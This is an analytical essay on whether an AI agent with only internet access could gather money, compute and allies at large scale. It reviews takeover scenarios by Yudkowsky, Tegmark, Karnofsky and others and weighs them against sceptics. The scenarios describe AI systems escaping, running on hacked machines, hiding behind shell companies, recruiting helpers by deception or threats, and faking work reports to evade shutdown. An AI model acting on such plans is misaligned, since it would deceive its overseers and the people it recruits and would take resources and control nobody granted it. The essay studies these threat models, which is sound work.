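# Whether internet access alone is enough for an AI system to acquire resources on a large scale

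## What counts as internet access alone, and what counts as large scale

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that works towards a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Agents can already browse the web, write software, send email and make payments. Some researchers who worry about losing control of AI expect that these abilities would let an agent gather money, computing power and influence on a large scale. Sceptics answer that an agent with no body and no legal standing would stay dependent on the people who own the machines, the bank accounts and the land. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because "internet access alone" and "large scale" can each mean several things.

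Suppose someone gives an agent a browser, an email address and $300 and tells it to make money. The agent might write a small program and offer it for sale, translate documents for strangers, or put the whole sum into a cryptocurrency. If it finds a customer, it needs an account to receive the payment. When Bottleneck Labs ran a test of this kind in 2026, it told the models to "make as much money as possible" (AI Daily Digest, 2026) and gave each one a checking account and an account with the payment company Stripe (Build Fast with AI, 2026). An agent that had to find its own way to get paid would face a different test.

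### Affordances, wallets and identity checks

An affordance is something an agent can do in its situation, such as sending a payment or renting a server, whether or not it has the skill to do it well. The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word for what an environment offers an animal, and AI safety researchers have borrowed it. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues use it for the resources and opportunities that a system's environment offers, and give internet access as an example. They distinguish three kinds of capability. Absolute capabilities are what a system could do given any set of affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after obtaining more affordances from its current situation. For example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers on its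 own could do so after browsing to an online calculator.

The dispute is over whether an AI system that starts with only internet access could, through a series of steps, gain control of something as large as a data centre. If it could not, the question is which step would fail.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes affordances from permissions, which are a system's authorisations to use those affordances. An agent may have a bank login but be forbidden to use it, and that rule works only while the agent obeys it or someone enforces it. A system's initial limits may also change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that operators may widen a system's role and that some deployments may let it obtain further help.

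A digital-only agent acts on the world only through a network connection and has no robot body of its own. It can still act offline through a human intermediary, a person who signs, carries, builds or vouches on its behalf, knowingly or not. An agent that rents a stranger's warehouse robot through a website is still digital-only, because the robot's owner can end the rental.

Banks, exchanges and some cloud providers verify who their clients are through identity checks, known as KYC ("know your customer"). These checks usually require a government document, which an AI system does not have, so an agent can pass only with a person's identity or a forged one.

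Whoever holds the secret key to a self-custodial cryptocurrency wallet controls it, and any computer can generate such a key in a moment. Creating the wallet requires no bank or proof of identity. The holder runs into difficulty later, when changing coins into dollars at an exchange that does check identity.

### What "alone" leaves open

Every agent starts with at least some running compute, meaning the processors and running time it needs to operate, copy itself or train a successor, and somebody pays for them. It may also start with accounts, cash or the legal identity of a human sponsor. An agent whose operator pays for model time can fail for months and keep trying, while a copy that has escaped from its developer and must find its own hardware has to succeed before the hardware's owner notices it.

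Having a sponsor matters even more than having cash. A sponsor is a person or company that knowingly supplies an agent with accounts, signs contracts and carries liability. The legal position is then fairly clear, because a business is using software and owns the proceeds. An unsponsored agent has no one who knowingly answers for it, even if it has tricked someone into lending their name. Evidence that a sponsored agent can run a profitable shop therefore does not show whether an unsponsored one could, because the sponsor may have supplied the very things that an agent with only internet access might be unable to get.

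The remaining variable is the agent's skill, and writers on the subject assume very different levels of it. Experiments test today's agents. Many of the arguments concern very large numbers of systems that can each do whatever a remote worker can. Others concern superintelligence, a system far better than any human at planning, persuasion and research. If a web shop run by an agent fails in 2026, that is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, and imagined scenarios in which a superintelligence succeeds are not evidence about the agents now on sale.

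### Missing means, missing skill and interference

An agent's attempt to gain resources can fail for three reasons. The agent may lack the means, so that no sequence of actions open to it would reach the goal. It may lack the skill to find or carry out a sequence that would work. Or its plan may work until someone stops it by freezing an account or switching off a server.

Real cases can combine the limits of internet access with a lack of time or money. In September 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* published an email from a sender that described itself as an autonomous agent. The sender said it had a rented server, $4.75 in a cryptocurrency wallet and 24 hours to reach $10, under rules that forbade it to borrow its operator's identity or forge documents. It reported that identity checks had not blocked it once in twenty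 hours, because it met other obstacles first. Stripe, PayPal and Upwork would have taken two days to pay out, which was past the deadline. A marketplace for AI agents accepted a wallet key only thirty seconds old, but the only task quick enough to help required a stake of $13.27, more than it had. These obstacles came from the time and money allowed in the exercise, and more time or another $10 would have removed them.

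A discussion site also deleted one of the sender's posts because the account was less than seven days old, which is clearly interference. Captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, are harder to classify, because they worked as a defence here but a more skilled agent might pass them. Nobody has confirmed any of this, and when a reader suggested that a person might be posing as an agent, Schneier replied "Possibly".

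The distinction matters for forecasting. Better models make up for a lack of skill, but a better model does not by itself give an agent a passport. Interference depends on whether anyone notices and cares, so an agent that earns $50 a day may carry on undisturbed where one that earns $50 million would not.

### Three levels of scale

The literature has no agreed thresholds for "large scale", so this section uses three provisional levels. At the lowest, self-funding, the agent's income covers the cost of running it, including model time. An agent whose shop clears $50 a day is not self-funding if its operator pays $100 a day for compute. Firm scale means an income of roughly $10 million to $1 billion a year. The bottom of that range is enough to employ a hundred people at $100,000 each. At strategic scale, an agent's resources rival those of the largest companies, which take in hundreds of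 billions of dollars a year, or of governments, the largest of which spend trillions.

A fund that starts at $300 needs about fifteen doublings to reach $10 million and about twenty-eight to reach $100 billion. The obstacles also change as it grows. A self-custodial wallet is enough for a freelancer's fee, but a hundred employees want a payroll, a tax record and an employer they can sue. Income is easier to count than other resources, but it is an imperfect measure of scale because influence over a legislature has no market price and stolen compute never shows up as revenue.

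### A person in a room

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and observe that a physically restrained person has little of it. That is true of a prisoner in chains, but much less obvious for someone who cannot leave a room but has a fast internet connection. Such a person is a useful stand-in for a digital-only agent.

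An able adult locked in a room with internet access, identity papers, a bank account, food and electricity, but no visitors, could plainly reach self-funding, since many people earn a living without ever meeting a client. Firm scale is also possible in principle, because the occupant can register a company online, hire managers and sign contracts electronically. Few occupants would manage it, mostly for the same reasons that few people outside the room do.

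Without identity papers, the occupant can still write code in return for cryptocurrency and use it to pay for a server, so self-funding remains possible. Operating at the scale of a firm becomes precarious, because the occupant cannot open the company's bank account or hold title to a building. A human intermediary must do both, and can keep the money. An AI system is in a weaker position than the occupant because it lacks the legal personhood that lets even someone without papers complain of theft to a court.

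Suppose a million people, this time with identity papers, work from separate rooms on one plan. If each clears $30,000 a year after living costs, together they bring in $30 billion, far above firm scale, and none of them needs unusual talent. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, similarly compares AI systems to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who act on Earth only through the internet. So numbers do change the answer, but only under certain conditions. Employers have to absorb a million extra workers without wages collapsing. Each copy of an AI agent also has to earn more than its compute costs, or a million copies only multiply the loss. And because copies of one model behave alike, a bank that learns to recognise one may be able to shut out the rest.

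Speed helps less than one might expect, because banks, customers, courts and construction crews keep their own pace. At a thousand times human pace, the occupant does a year's work in under nine hours, which is a great advantage in writing software or spotting a mispriced asset. But a two-day bank transfer still takes two days, which for the occupant is a wait of five and a half years. Speed helps most against interference. If a fraud department needs a day to react, the occupant has nearly three years of working time before it does.

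The hard case is a million fast AI systems with no legal identity. They could do a great deal of work but would have no secure way to own what they earned. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the systems could make up for this by trading their work for enough help from people.

### Why arguments about power-seeking need an answer

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted". In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. The robot would want more computing power to improve its play and money to pay for chess books and tutors. He concludes that this harmless-looking goal would motivate it to break into computers and rob banks.

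In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An agent may also want some power without wanting nearly enough to control humanity. The chess example also leaves open whether the robot has the means to succeed. A robot that expects the police to catch and unplug it should leave the bank alone, because being unplugged would lose it every future game. Omohundro recommends laws and enforcement for autonomous systems, which makes sense only if the expected consequences of an attempt affect the decision.

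In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) accounts for what an agent gives up to gain power. He models the agent as an expected-utility maximiser, which scores every outcome between 0 and 1 and picks the plan with the highest probability-weighted average score. He defines power as the range of results the agent can bring about. He proves that if this range is wider in every direction in one situation than in another, an agent with randomly drawn goals will almost surely prefer the first situation. Extra money or compute comes close to widening the range in this way, but only with "quite a bit of idealization", because most real choices close some options while opening others.

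He also proves that no measure of power that ranks every pair of situations can reliably predict which situation such an agent will choose. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes worthless wants the ability to bring about the few good ones.

One of Tarsney's cases shows what the means contribute. An agent can stay as it is, or it can gamble: with probability *p* it ends in failure, and otherwise it gains power. It will gamble if *p* is small enough, and comparing the average scores gives the threshold:

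*p* < (U_power − U_now) / (U_power − U_fail)

In an invented example, failure means deletion and scores 0, and the present situation scores 0.5. A profitable web shop that would raise the score to 0.6 justifies a risk of failure of up to about 17 percent. Near-absolute power, with a score close to 1, justifies a risk of up to about 50 percent. But if the present situation already scores 0.95, even near-absolute power justifies a risk of only about 5 percent. If trying also lowers the score by a fixed amount, the justifiable risk is smaller in each case.

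Tarsney argues that absolute or near-absolute power will tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless their prospects without it are already very good or they would lose a great deal by seeking it. In a world of many competing powers, where nobody can aspire to anything like absolute power, we may be able to predict relatively little about what agents will do from the usefulness of power. He does not claim that any AI system will get a chance at such power, or that real systems will have random goals.

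Internet access affects two quantities in the inequality, the likelihood that an attempt fails and the power that a success could bring. If internet access lets an agent do no more than run a web shop, Tarsney's stronger result hardly applies to digital-only agents. Even strategic scale falls short of near-absolute power, since the largest companies and governments have rivals, and it would matter to his argument mainly as a step toward such power. Self-funding matters less to the argument. It helps an agent survive by ending its dependence on an operator's willingness to pay for its servers, and Tarsney counts survival as a gain in power because an agent that no longer runs can bring about nothing further.

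## The case that internet access is enough

Writers who think an internet connection would be enough have argued for it in two ways. Some start with a superintelligence and reason that such a capable system would be able to obtain almost anything through a network connection. Holden Karnofsky starts instead with AI systems of ordinary human skill, numerous enough to form a second workforce. The two arguments rest on different assumptions, so an objection that refutes one may not apply to the other.

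### Superintelligence and a parcel of proteins

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, responds to the objection that a fast mind is no great threat because it can operate machinery only as fast as people carry out its instructions. He asks readers to imagine a whole human civilisation shut in a box, able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. The people inside would put all their ingenuity into finding the quickest way to build faster arms, and he expects an AI to do the same.

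In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI first learns enough about how proteins fold to design DNA whose protein products do particular jobs. It emails the sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order and ship it by courier, as many already did in 2008. It gets at least one person it finds online to receive the vials and mix them, by payment, blackmail or deception. The proteins then form a crude molecular machine that takes instructions from outside, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker. That machine builds a better one, and so on, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom. He guesses that this might take a week from the moment the AI could solve protein folding. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience that week as about 19,500 years.

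Yudkowsky's scenario requires little money. The AI has to pay laboratory fees and perhaps a bribe, and he does not say where it gets the money, though an agent that could pay its own running costs could probably find it. The AI then jumps past strategic scale without ever running a business. He thinks people who picture an AI making a fortune on the stock market underestimate it because they are imagining a human genius. He writes that to say intelligence is no match for money is to talk "as if mice used money". Humans started with no assets and invented money themselves, but they had hands, which a digital-only agent lacks.

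Yudkowsky's general claim is that a capable system would chain small abilities together, as a hacker combines several minor flaws to take over a computer, and would try another route if one were blocked. He did not offer the story as a forecast. He warns in the same chapter that every added detail makes a story less probable, and he calls this one "strictly something I am thinking of". Programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now predict the shapes of most natural proteins, which was a large part of the story's first step, but nobody has built the machine in the beaker.

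A long list of routes supports the argument more strongly when the routes are independent. If a route has five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the whole route has about a 3 percent chance of working. With fifty such independent routes, the chance that at least one works is about 80 percent. But if all fifty depend on the same step, such as finding a person who will accept a parcel, the chance that any of them works cannot exceed the chance of completing that step.

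In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom based the argument on abilities he called "cognitive superpowers". In Cold Takes, Karnofsky lists what Bostrom imagines such a system doing: researching how to build better AI, hacking software across the world, manipulating people, quickly generating vast wealth, out-planning its opponents and inventing weapons that it can build cheaply. The research ability matters most, because a system that can improve itself can acquire the rest. Nearly all of these are skills, so even if a system had them, proponents would still need to show that enough skill makes up for missing means and defeats interference. Karnofsky's summary puts the wealth under the control of the AI "or any human allies", which leaves open whether the AI could hold it alone.

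Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that people believe an AI is stuck in a box because they don't imagine it being even as resourceful as they would be in its place. They say companies may well put AI systems in charge of fleets of robots, and that the longer AI takes to become clever, the more robots there will be to take over. But they think it plausible that a superintelligence could manage without robots and would need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". Those assistants would have to do a little more than the people in the 2008 story, since anyone with access to a biolab probably has an employer and colleagues who might notice something unusual.

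### How Tegmark's Prometheus makes its money

The physicist Max Tegmark gives much more detail about how an AI could make money, in two versions of a story in *Life 3.0* (2017). In the prelude, which the magazine Nautilus reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man*, a secretive team inside a technology company owns an AI called Prometheus and keeps it off the internet. In the second version, later in the book, Prometheus escapes and has to support itself.

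In the first telling, the team launches Prometheus on a Friday morning and by nightfall is ready to sell its work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anonymous workers earn small sums for tasks such as transcribing audio or classifying pictures. Prometheus can do about half the kinds of task on offer. It writes a small program for each kind, and the team runs these programs on rented cloud computers, earning more than two dollars for every dollar spent on rent. Customers usually pay after about eight hours and the team spends the proceeds on more computing, so its money doubles every eight hours. Income levels off at about $1 million a day, because the site is running short of tasks and higher earnings would attract attention. That is equivalent to $365 million a year, so the team has reached firm scale in a weekend.

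The team then looks for a larger source of income. It passes over the stock market because it expects far better returns from selling its own products. Computer games look best, since the team estimates that $1 million of computing could produce a game that earns $250 million in a week, and that a stream of such games would soon earn $10 billion. But a game needs full access to the customer's machine, so the team could not contain any code Prometheus had hidden in it. The team therefore sells animated series at 49 cents an episode. Its media company takes in $10 million a day within a month of launching and over $100 million a day after three months, or more than $36 billion a year. The team then builds data centres, which it owns through shell companies, and hires scientists and engineers who believe that Prometheus's research reports come from colleagues at other sites.

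People make most of this possible. In the months before the launch, the team opened thousands of Mechanical Turk accounts in the names of invented people and set up shell companies. After the launch, the team buys the advertising and recruits the staff. In this version, Prometheus is a sponsored agent whose sponsor is well prepared and dishonest.

The escaped Prometheus is much closer to an agent with internet access alone. It starts "broke, homeless and alone", running on computers it has hacked. It earns its first million on Mechanical Turk in a day and moves to a rented cloud facility. It then sells the games that the team had been afraid to sell, which bring in $250 million in the first week and soon $10 billion. Through each game, it secretly uses a fifth of the player's processing power for its own calculations. It also starts hiring people straight away, through a network of shell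 companies. Its spokespeople think they work for a large organisation, but almost everyone they meet by video is a simulation.

The team's rate of growth does not explain the first day's income. At eightfold growth per day, an agent would have to start with about $140,000 to make a profit of $1 million by the next morning, and one that started with a single dollar would need nearly a week. The escaped Prometheus can go faster only because it uses hacked computers, which it gets for free, in place of starting capital. Tegmark also has it earning on Mechanical Turk "right away" without explaining whose accounts it uses, although the team had needed months to prepare theirs.

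Tegmark points out other weaknesses himself. He chose the scenario from the fastest and most dramatic end of the range, and he tells readers to take it with a grain of salt. The profits also depend on a monopoly. If rival companies had software that could do the same tasks, he writes, competition would push the price of the work down to almost nothing, making it hard to double your money even once a year. This weakness is serious now that several companies sell capable AI models to anyone. To make such profits, an escaped system would have to be far better than those models or find work they cannot do.

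### Karnofsky's second workforce

In his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky briefly considers a world with many AI systems of roughly human ability, which he compares to a conflict between nations, but he doubts that AI would stop at that level. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks that level is dangerous enough. In a 2022 essay in Cold Takes, he imagines an AI that can do roughly anything a person could do working remotely from a computer, and asks how many copies its developer could run.

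The answer depends on the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, on the assumption that such a system arrives around 2036. Training takes about 10³⁰ basic arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing power that trained the system could instead supply

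10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3 × 10⁸ copy-years,

or roughly 300 million copies running for a year each. Karnofsky rounds this to "several hundred million". It would be more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The estimate is very sensitive to what goes into it. If a copy needed ten times as much computing to do a person's job, the same hardware would run 30 million.

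The copies could then increase their numbers by earning money to rent more hardware and by finding ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Karnofsky assumes they have the skills of unusually well-paid people, such as scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders. He says it is hard to know how fast they could make money, but he thinks they could end up with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one.

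Karnofsky compares AI systems to skilled people on another planet who have only the internet, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks an opponent needs a body to be dangerous. But the people on that planet have their own land and power stations, which nobody on Earth can switch off. AI systems would have to obtain these, because they run on machines in buildings that belong to someone else. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for them.

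He therefore adds an "AI headquarters", a property where the systems can run servers and build things without fear of a shutdown. They might recruit human allies by deception, threats, or a sincere promise of good treatment once the AI systems are in charge. The systems would give these allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and the allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names. Because the headquarters would officially belong to people, the authorities could find it very hard to detect the danger. Alternatively, the systems might fake their work reports and use their own company's servers as the headquarters, or make a deal with a government. A headquarters could then acquire enough weapons and allies to deter an attack, as many small countries have done.

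### The premises of the argument

Despite their differences, the authors draw on a common set of premises:

1. People already make and hold a great deal of wealth online, where an agent can earn it.
2. Money or persuasion can get people to do whatever requires hands, a signature or a legal name.
3. An AI system can copy itself and work faster than people, so it can earn far more than any one person.
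4. The agent can keep what it gains for long enough to use it.

If all four claims hold, an agent that starts with only an internet connection can reach strategic scale. No author defends all four with equal care.

Tegmark does the most to defend the premise that an AI could get rich online. Almost all the sums in his story are invented. The exception is the more than $400 million that the game *Skyrim* grossed in its first week in 2011, a figure Nautilus repeats. This shows how much a pure software product can earn, but not that a seller without a publisher, a reputation or a bank account could earn as much. Karnofsky largely assumes the premise, with a few words about research and trading. Yudkowsky's 2008 story barely depends on it.

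Every version relies on human help. Yudkowsky's chapter assumes that one suitable person exists, which is easy to believe when the job is to receive a parcel and mix the contents. Karnofsky defends the premise that people would help by listing ways to recruit them, and Yudkowsky and Soares defend it in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies by pointing out that even humans get a lot done without using their own physical strength. The employees in Tegmark's scenario help because they think they have ordinary jobs. These arguments make the premise plausible but are not evidence for it. Experiments in which agents hire people have since begun to provide some evidence.

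Karnofsky uses his calculation to argue that copying would make an AI powerful, and Yudkowsky uses physics to argue the same about speed. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 150 metres per second, half a millionth of the speed of light, and Yudkowsky concludes that a brain could in principle work a million times faster than ours without being any smaller or cooler. Both arguments concern how much work an AI could do, but Tegmark's remarks on competition suggest that its income might not grow at the same rate. Karnofsky's virtual economy partly answers this concern, because copies that trade with one another do not need human customers for every sale. They would still have to buy electricity and processors from outside that economy.

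The authors disagree most about how the agent would keep its gains. In Yudkowsky's story, the AI has nanotechnology within a week, before anyone can react, so it never has to defend a fortune. If the laboratory work took years, the AI would need a way to protect itself in the meantime. Tegmark relies on secrecy, but he also describes an alternative ending in which armed federal agents raid the team's headquarters, and he says that a project so large would be hard to hide from state surveillance even today. Only Karnofsky works out a defence in any detail. He calls it speculative and offers it as examples of how a large population of AI systems might avoid being switched off.

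### Where the first computers and allies come from

Karnofsky's argument has a gap when applied to an agent with only internet access. The several hundred million copies he describes run on the computers that trained the original, which a developer bought and can turn off. A copy that escaped with only a network connection would start alone. It would have to acquire computing power before it could run many copies of itself, so the number of copies cannot explain how it got the computing power.

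Karnofsky replies that the computing power will be available however widely people deploy AI. If AI is profitable, companies will run enormous numbers of copies and use them throughout the economy, perhaps even to control robots and weapons. If people are cautious and run only a few, most of the world's computers will be free for other uses, and an escaped system will have little competition when it rents or hacks them. A single AI could break into enough servers to run a few copies, recruit a few people and start making money. From outside, the operation might look like a group of people renting servers for a trading business.

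The reply is reasonable, but its two halves support different conclusions. In the world full of AI systems, people have already given them computing power, work and perhaps robots. Karnofsky also assumes that the systems coordinate against humanity, including many that people are counting on for help. That may be a realistic danger, but these systems start with much more than internet access. Only the world with few AI systems tests whether internet access alone is enough, and there the agent starts without the several hundred million copies in the calculation. Its success depends on whether the first few copies can stay hidden and earn more than they cost to run.

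The headquarters raises the same difficulty with people, since someone has to sign the lease. The reply is again that billions of people are online and the agent needs only a handful. But it has to find them without alarming the others. Suppose one person in 10,000 would knowingly work for an AI that wanted its own territory, and one in 100 would report the offer. An agent that approached people at random would then be reported about 100 times for every ally it gained. Careful selection would improve those odds, and a very persuasive system might improve them a great deal.

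An agent can avoid most of the problem by not telling people what they are working for, as Tegmark's Prometheus does. A contractor who installs servers for an ordinary-looking company has nothing to report. Such a client will seem less unusual as more genuine businesses use AI agents to rent computers and hire staff. Unwitting helpers are much easier to find than knowing allies, and they may be enough to build a data centre. But the company that owns the data centre also needs a legal owner, and an owner who doesn't know whom they serve has no reason to keep it running when the police arrive or someone makes a better offer.

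## The case that a digital-only agent stays weak

Sceptics think an agent would stay weak because it would depend on people for almost everything it needed. Some expect AI to become extremely capable but doubt that capability would bring it money, machines and allies. One reason is that institutions may decide how much power a capable system gets. Another is that most human ability may come from tools, surroundings and other people, so a better mind would add less than one might expect. A third is that a plan with many steps fails if any one of them fails.

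### Capability and power

An AI system can be very good at a task without being in a position to do it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) base their view of the future on this difference. They call "intelligence" and "superintelligence" slippery concepts, and they separate intelligence into capability, which is how well a system can perform tasks, and power, which is its ability to modify its environment (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They think power is what matters when judging how AI will affect the world.

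A model that can pick shares better than any fund manager still has no power if it has no brokerage account. If a fund lets it manage $1 million, it gains a little power, but the fund can take that back by closing the account.

In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the Substack writer dkalish locates the main disagreement using a diagram from the essay that shows how more capable AI could lead to a loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence assume that a more capable system will almost inevitably become more powerful, so they focus on controlling powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume this, and they look for safety in the institutions, incentives and regulations that affect how much power a system gets.

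Capability is distinct from power, but this does not show that a digital-only agent must stay weak, because a capable system may still find a way to gain power. An agent with stolen identity papers, or with enough cryptocurrency to pay someone who has real ones, might gain power that no institution meant to give it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish AI methods, the applications built with them, and the adoption of those applications, and argue that each moves at its own pace. A new model might appear in a month, while a hospital takes years to change how it works. Slow adoption would limit a sponsored agent, whose customers have to decide to use AI. It would limit an unsponsored agent less, because an agent that passes for a human freelancer does not need anyone to adopt AI. It would still matter at larger scales, because software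 could run fewer factories and offices.

"AI as Normal Technology" describes AI as a tool that people can and should control, and presents this view as a description of the present, a prediction and a recommendation. Institutions restrain an agent only if the people in them choose to, and dkalish expects the profit motive and the rivalry between the United States and China to speed adoption past some of the obstacles. Bottleneck Labs gave each of its test models a checking account, a power that an agent without a sponsor would have had to acquire itself.

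*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether people will stay in charge. It interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to make most of a chief executive's decisions, and asks what would be left for human brains to do. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is, in effect, that a growing share of people's work will consist of controlling AI. This is a good answer if the supervisors understand what they approve and can refuse it, but the AI already has much of the power if they approve a thousand purchases a day without reading them.

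*AI as Normal Technology* presents itself as a statement of a worldview rather than a defense of a proposition, and it does not answer opposing arguments point by point. It rejects scenarios in which AI improves explosively and treats the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent. It forecasts the median outcome and gives no probabilities, so someone who worries about the worst tenth of outcomes could accept the forecast and still worry. The clearest evidence against its view would be an unsponsored agent that gained substantial resources and kept them after banks and governments tried to seize them.

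### Tools, surroundings and other people

In 2017, François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, published an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses humans. Yudkowsky disputed the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He quotes Chollet at length, and the claims that follow come from those quotations.

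Chollet argues that a mind is one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read, and a clever child raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". Expecting a better brain alone to achieve more, he says, is like expecting a whole factory to produce more because its conveyor belt runs faster. He also points out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world or solve most of its great problems. He concludes that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body today, would probably achieve no more than a smart human.

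Yudkowsky replies that the differences between people are tiny compared with the differences between possible minds. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than anyone else's, nor 10,000 times faster. The fact that the smartest chimpanzee cannot build a rocket does not show that humans cannot reach the Moon. His best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself and became far better than players who drew on centuries of human study.

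AlphaGo Zero refutes the general claim that a single system can never outdo what a civilisation has learned, but it is weaker evidence that an AI could get rich. An agent cannot practise on a real bank's fraud checks a million times, as a program can practise Go, because the bank would notice. Chollet's evidence about clever people is relevant to an AI of roughly human talent. But because people cannot copy themselves, it doesn't address Karnofsky's argument, which relies on the number of such systems.

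Yudkowsky also cites a chess match to show that human brains combine inefficiently. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves through an online forum. This example counts against the expectation that hundreds of millions of ordinary AI workers would overwhelm humanity, unless they combine much better than people do. Yudkowsky attributes the inefficiency to the slowness of human speech, which might not limit AI systems.

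In *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that thinking cannot replace work in the world. He quotes a story nearly the same as Yudkowsky's, in which an AI orders proteins by email and has a tiny machine within days. Kelly calls the belief behind it "thinkism" and says it confuses intelligence with work. He argues that no mind could discover how the human body works just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because they do not contain the necessary data. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's, he says, would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles.

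Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science. He also accepts that people can run simulations faster than life, but they have to check a simulated cell against a real one, and the real one grows at its own pace. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If a share *w* of a project's time goes on waiting for the world, and an AI does the rest *s* times faster than people do, then the whole project speeds up by a factor of

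1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *s*).

If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting, thinking a thousand times faster makes the project just under ten times faster, and even infinite speed could not do better than ten. MIRI published a guess by Yudkowsky that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress fifty times faster. By the same formula, they would spend about 2 percent of their time waiting before the speedup. He was imagining people who need only computers, while Kelly was writing in The Technium about cells and colliders, so both could be right. An agent that sells software spends little time waiting for laboratories, but it still has to wait for customers.

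A better scientist may also spend a smaller share of time waiting, by needing fewer experiments or running more of them at once. To refute Kelly, an AI would have to use existing data to make discoveries that specialists had thought required new experiments. AlphaFold partly does this. It predicts protein structures that would take a laboratory months to determine, but it learned from structures that people had spent decades measuring.

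In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk to programmers in Zagreb published on Idle Words, the software developer Maciej Ceglowski asks how Stephen Hawking, a brilliant physicist who was almost completely paralysed, could have got his cat into a carrier. Hawking could have studied cats for years and still been unable to move one that refused. Ceglowski argues that a new AI on a server would be in much the same position. It "would have to talk to people to get what it wants", and being far more intelligent than people does not guarantee that it could think like one.

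The comparison with Hawking and the cat leaves out that people, unlike cats, understand language and want money. Hawking also had assistants, who would presumably have put the cat in the carrier if he had asked. An agent would need remarkable powers of persuasion to get unwilling people to act, but it might not need them if it could look for willing people.

Ceglowski adds that even organised humans can lose to less intelligent creatures. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns on trucks tried to kill the emus that were troubling farmers, but the emus defeated them by scattering. The story is evidence against the idea that intelligence always wins, but AI copies spread over thousands of rented and stolen computers could scatter too, which would put humans in the soldiers' position.

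Ceglowski's last relevant argument, which is close to Chollet's, is that intelligence is spread across a civilisation and does not belong to individual minds. He gives the example of the American comedy *Gilligan's Island*, whose castaways never manage to build a boat, even though one of them is a professor who can make a radio out of coconuts. He adds that Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip if they were stranded on a desert island.

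This is true of chips, but Chollet himself lists books, mathematics, science and the internet among the stores of human intelligence outside our heads, and a digital-only agent with internet access can read most of what is in them. The agent has no chip factory, but neither do many rich technology companies, which buy their chips from a manufacturer. The argument therefore shows that an agent would depend on other people's factories. It would stay weak only if the factories' owners refused to deal with it or could cut it off, so the dispute is again about institutions. An agent that ran its own chip factory without human suppliers would refute the stronger claim that this dependence is permanent, but nothing close to that exists.

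### Every step has to succeed

Even an agent with plenty to sell would have to earn money, hide that it is an AI, convert its earnings into a form that ordinary sellers accept, hire people, and survive long enough to use what they build.

People were arguing about these stages online long before there were AI agents to test. In one exchange, someone imagined an AI that made a fortune by insider trading and hired people to buy equipment for it. A sceptic answered that the money would be hard to use. He argued that it is hard to build a huge company behind false identities or a front man, because running a company takes practical knowledge, dealings with real people and a lot of time. He could not see an AI creating a new Intel or Apple within a few years without the AI's makers noticing.

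The sceptic also listed nine conditions that must all hold for an AI to take over computers across the internet, including that its makers don't see what it is doing, that the stolen machines suit its calculations, and that the gains are worth the risk of discovery. An opponent thought he greatly overestimated the difficulty, since at least dozens of people had each hacked computers on a huge scale by themselves. A network of hacked machines was already mining Bitcoin for its owner. These precedents are good evidence about breaking into computers and staying hidden there, but they provide little evidence about running a large company under a false name, which was the harder part of the objection.

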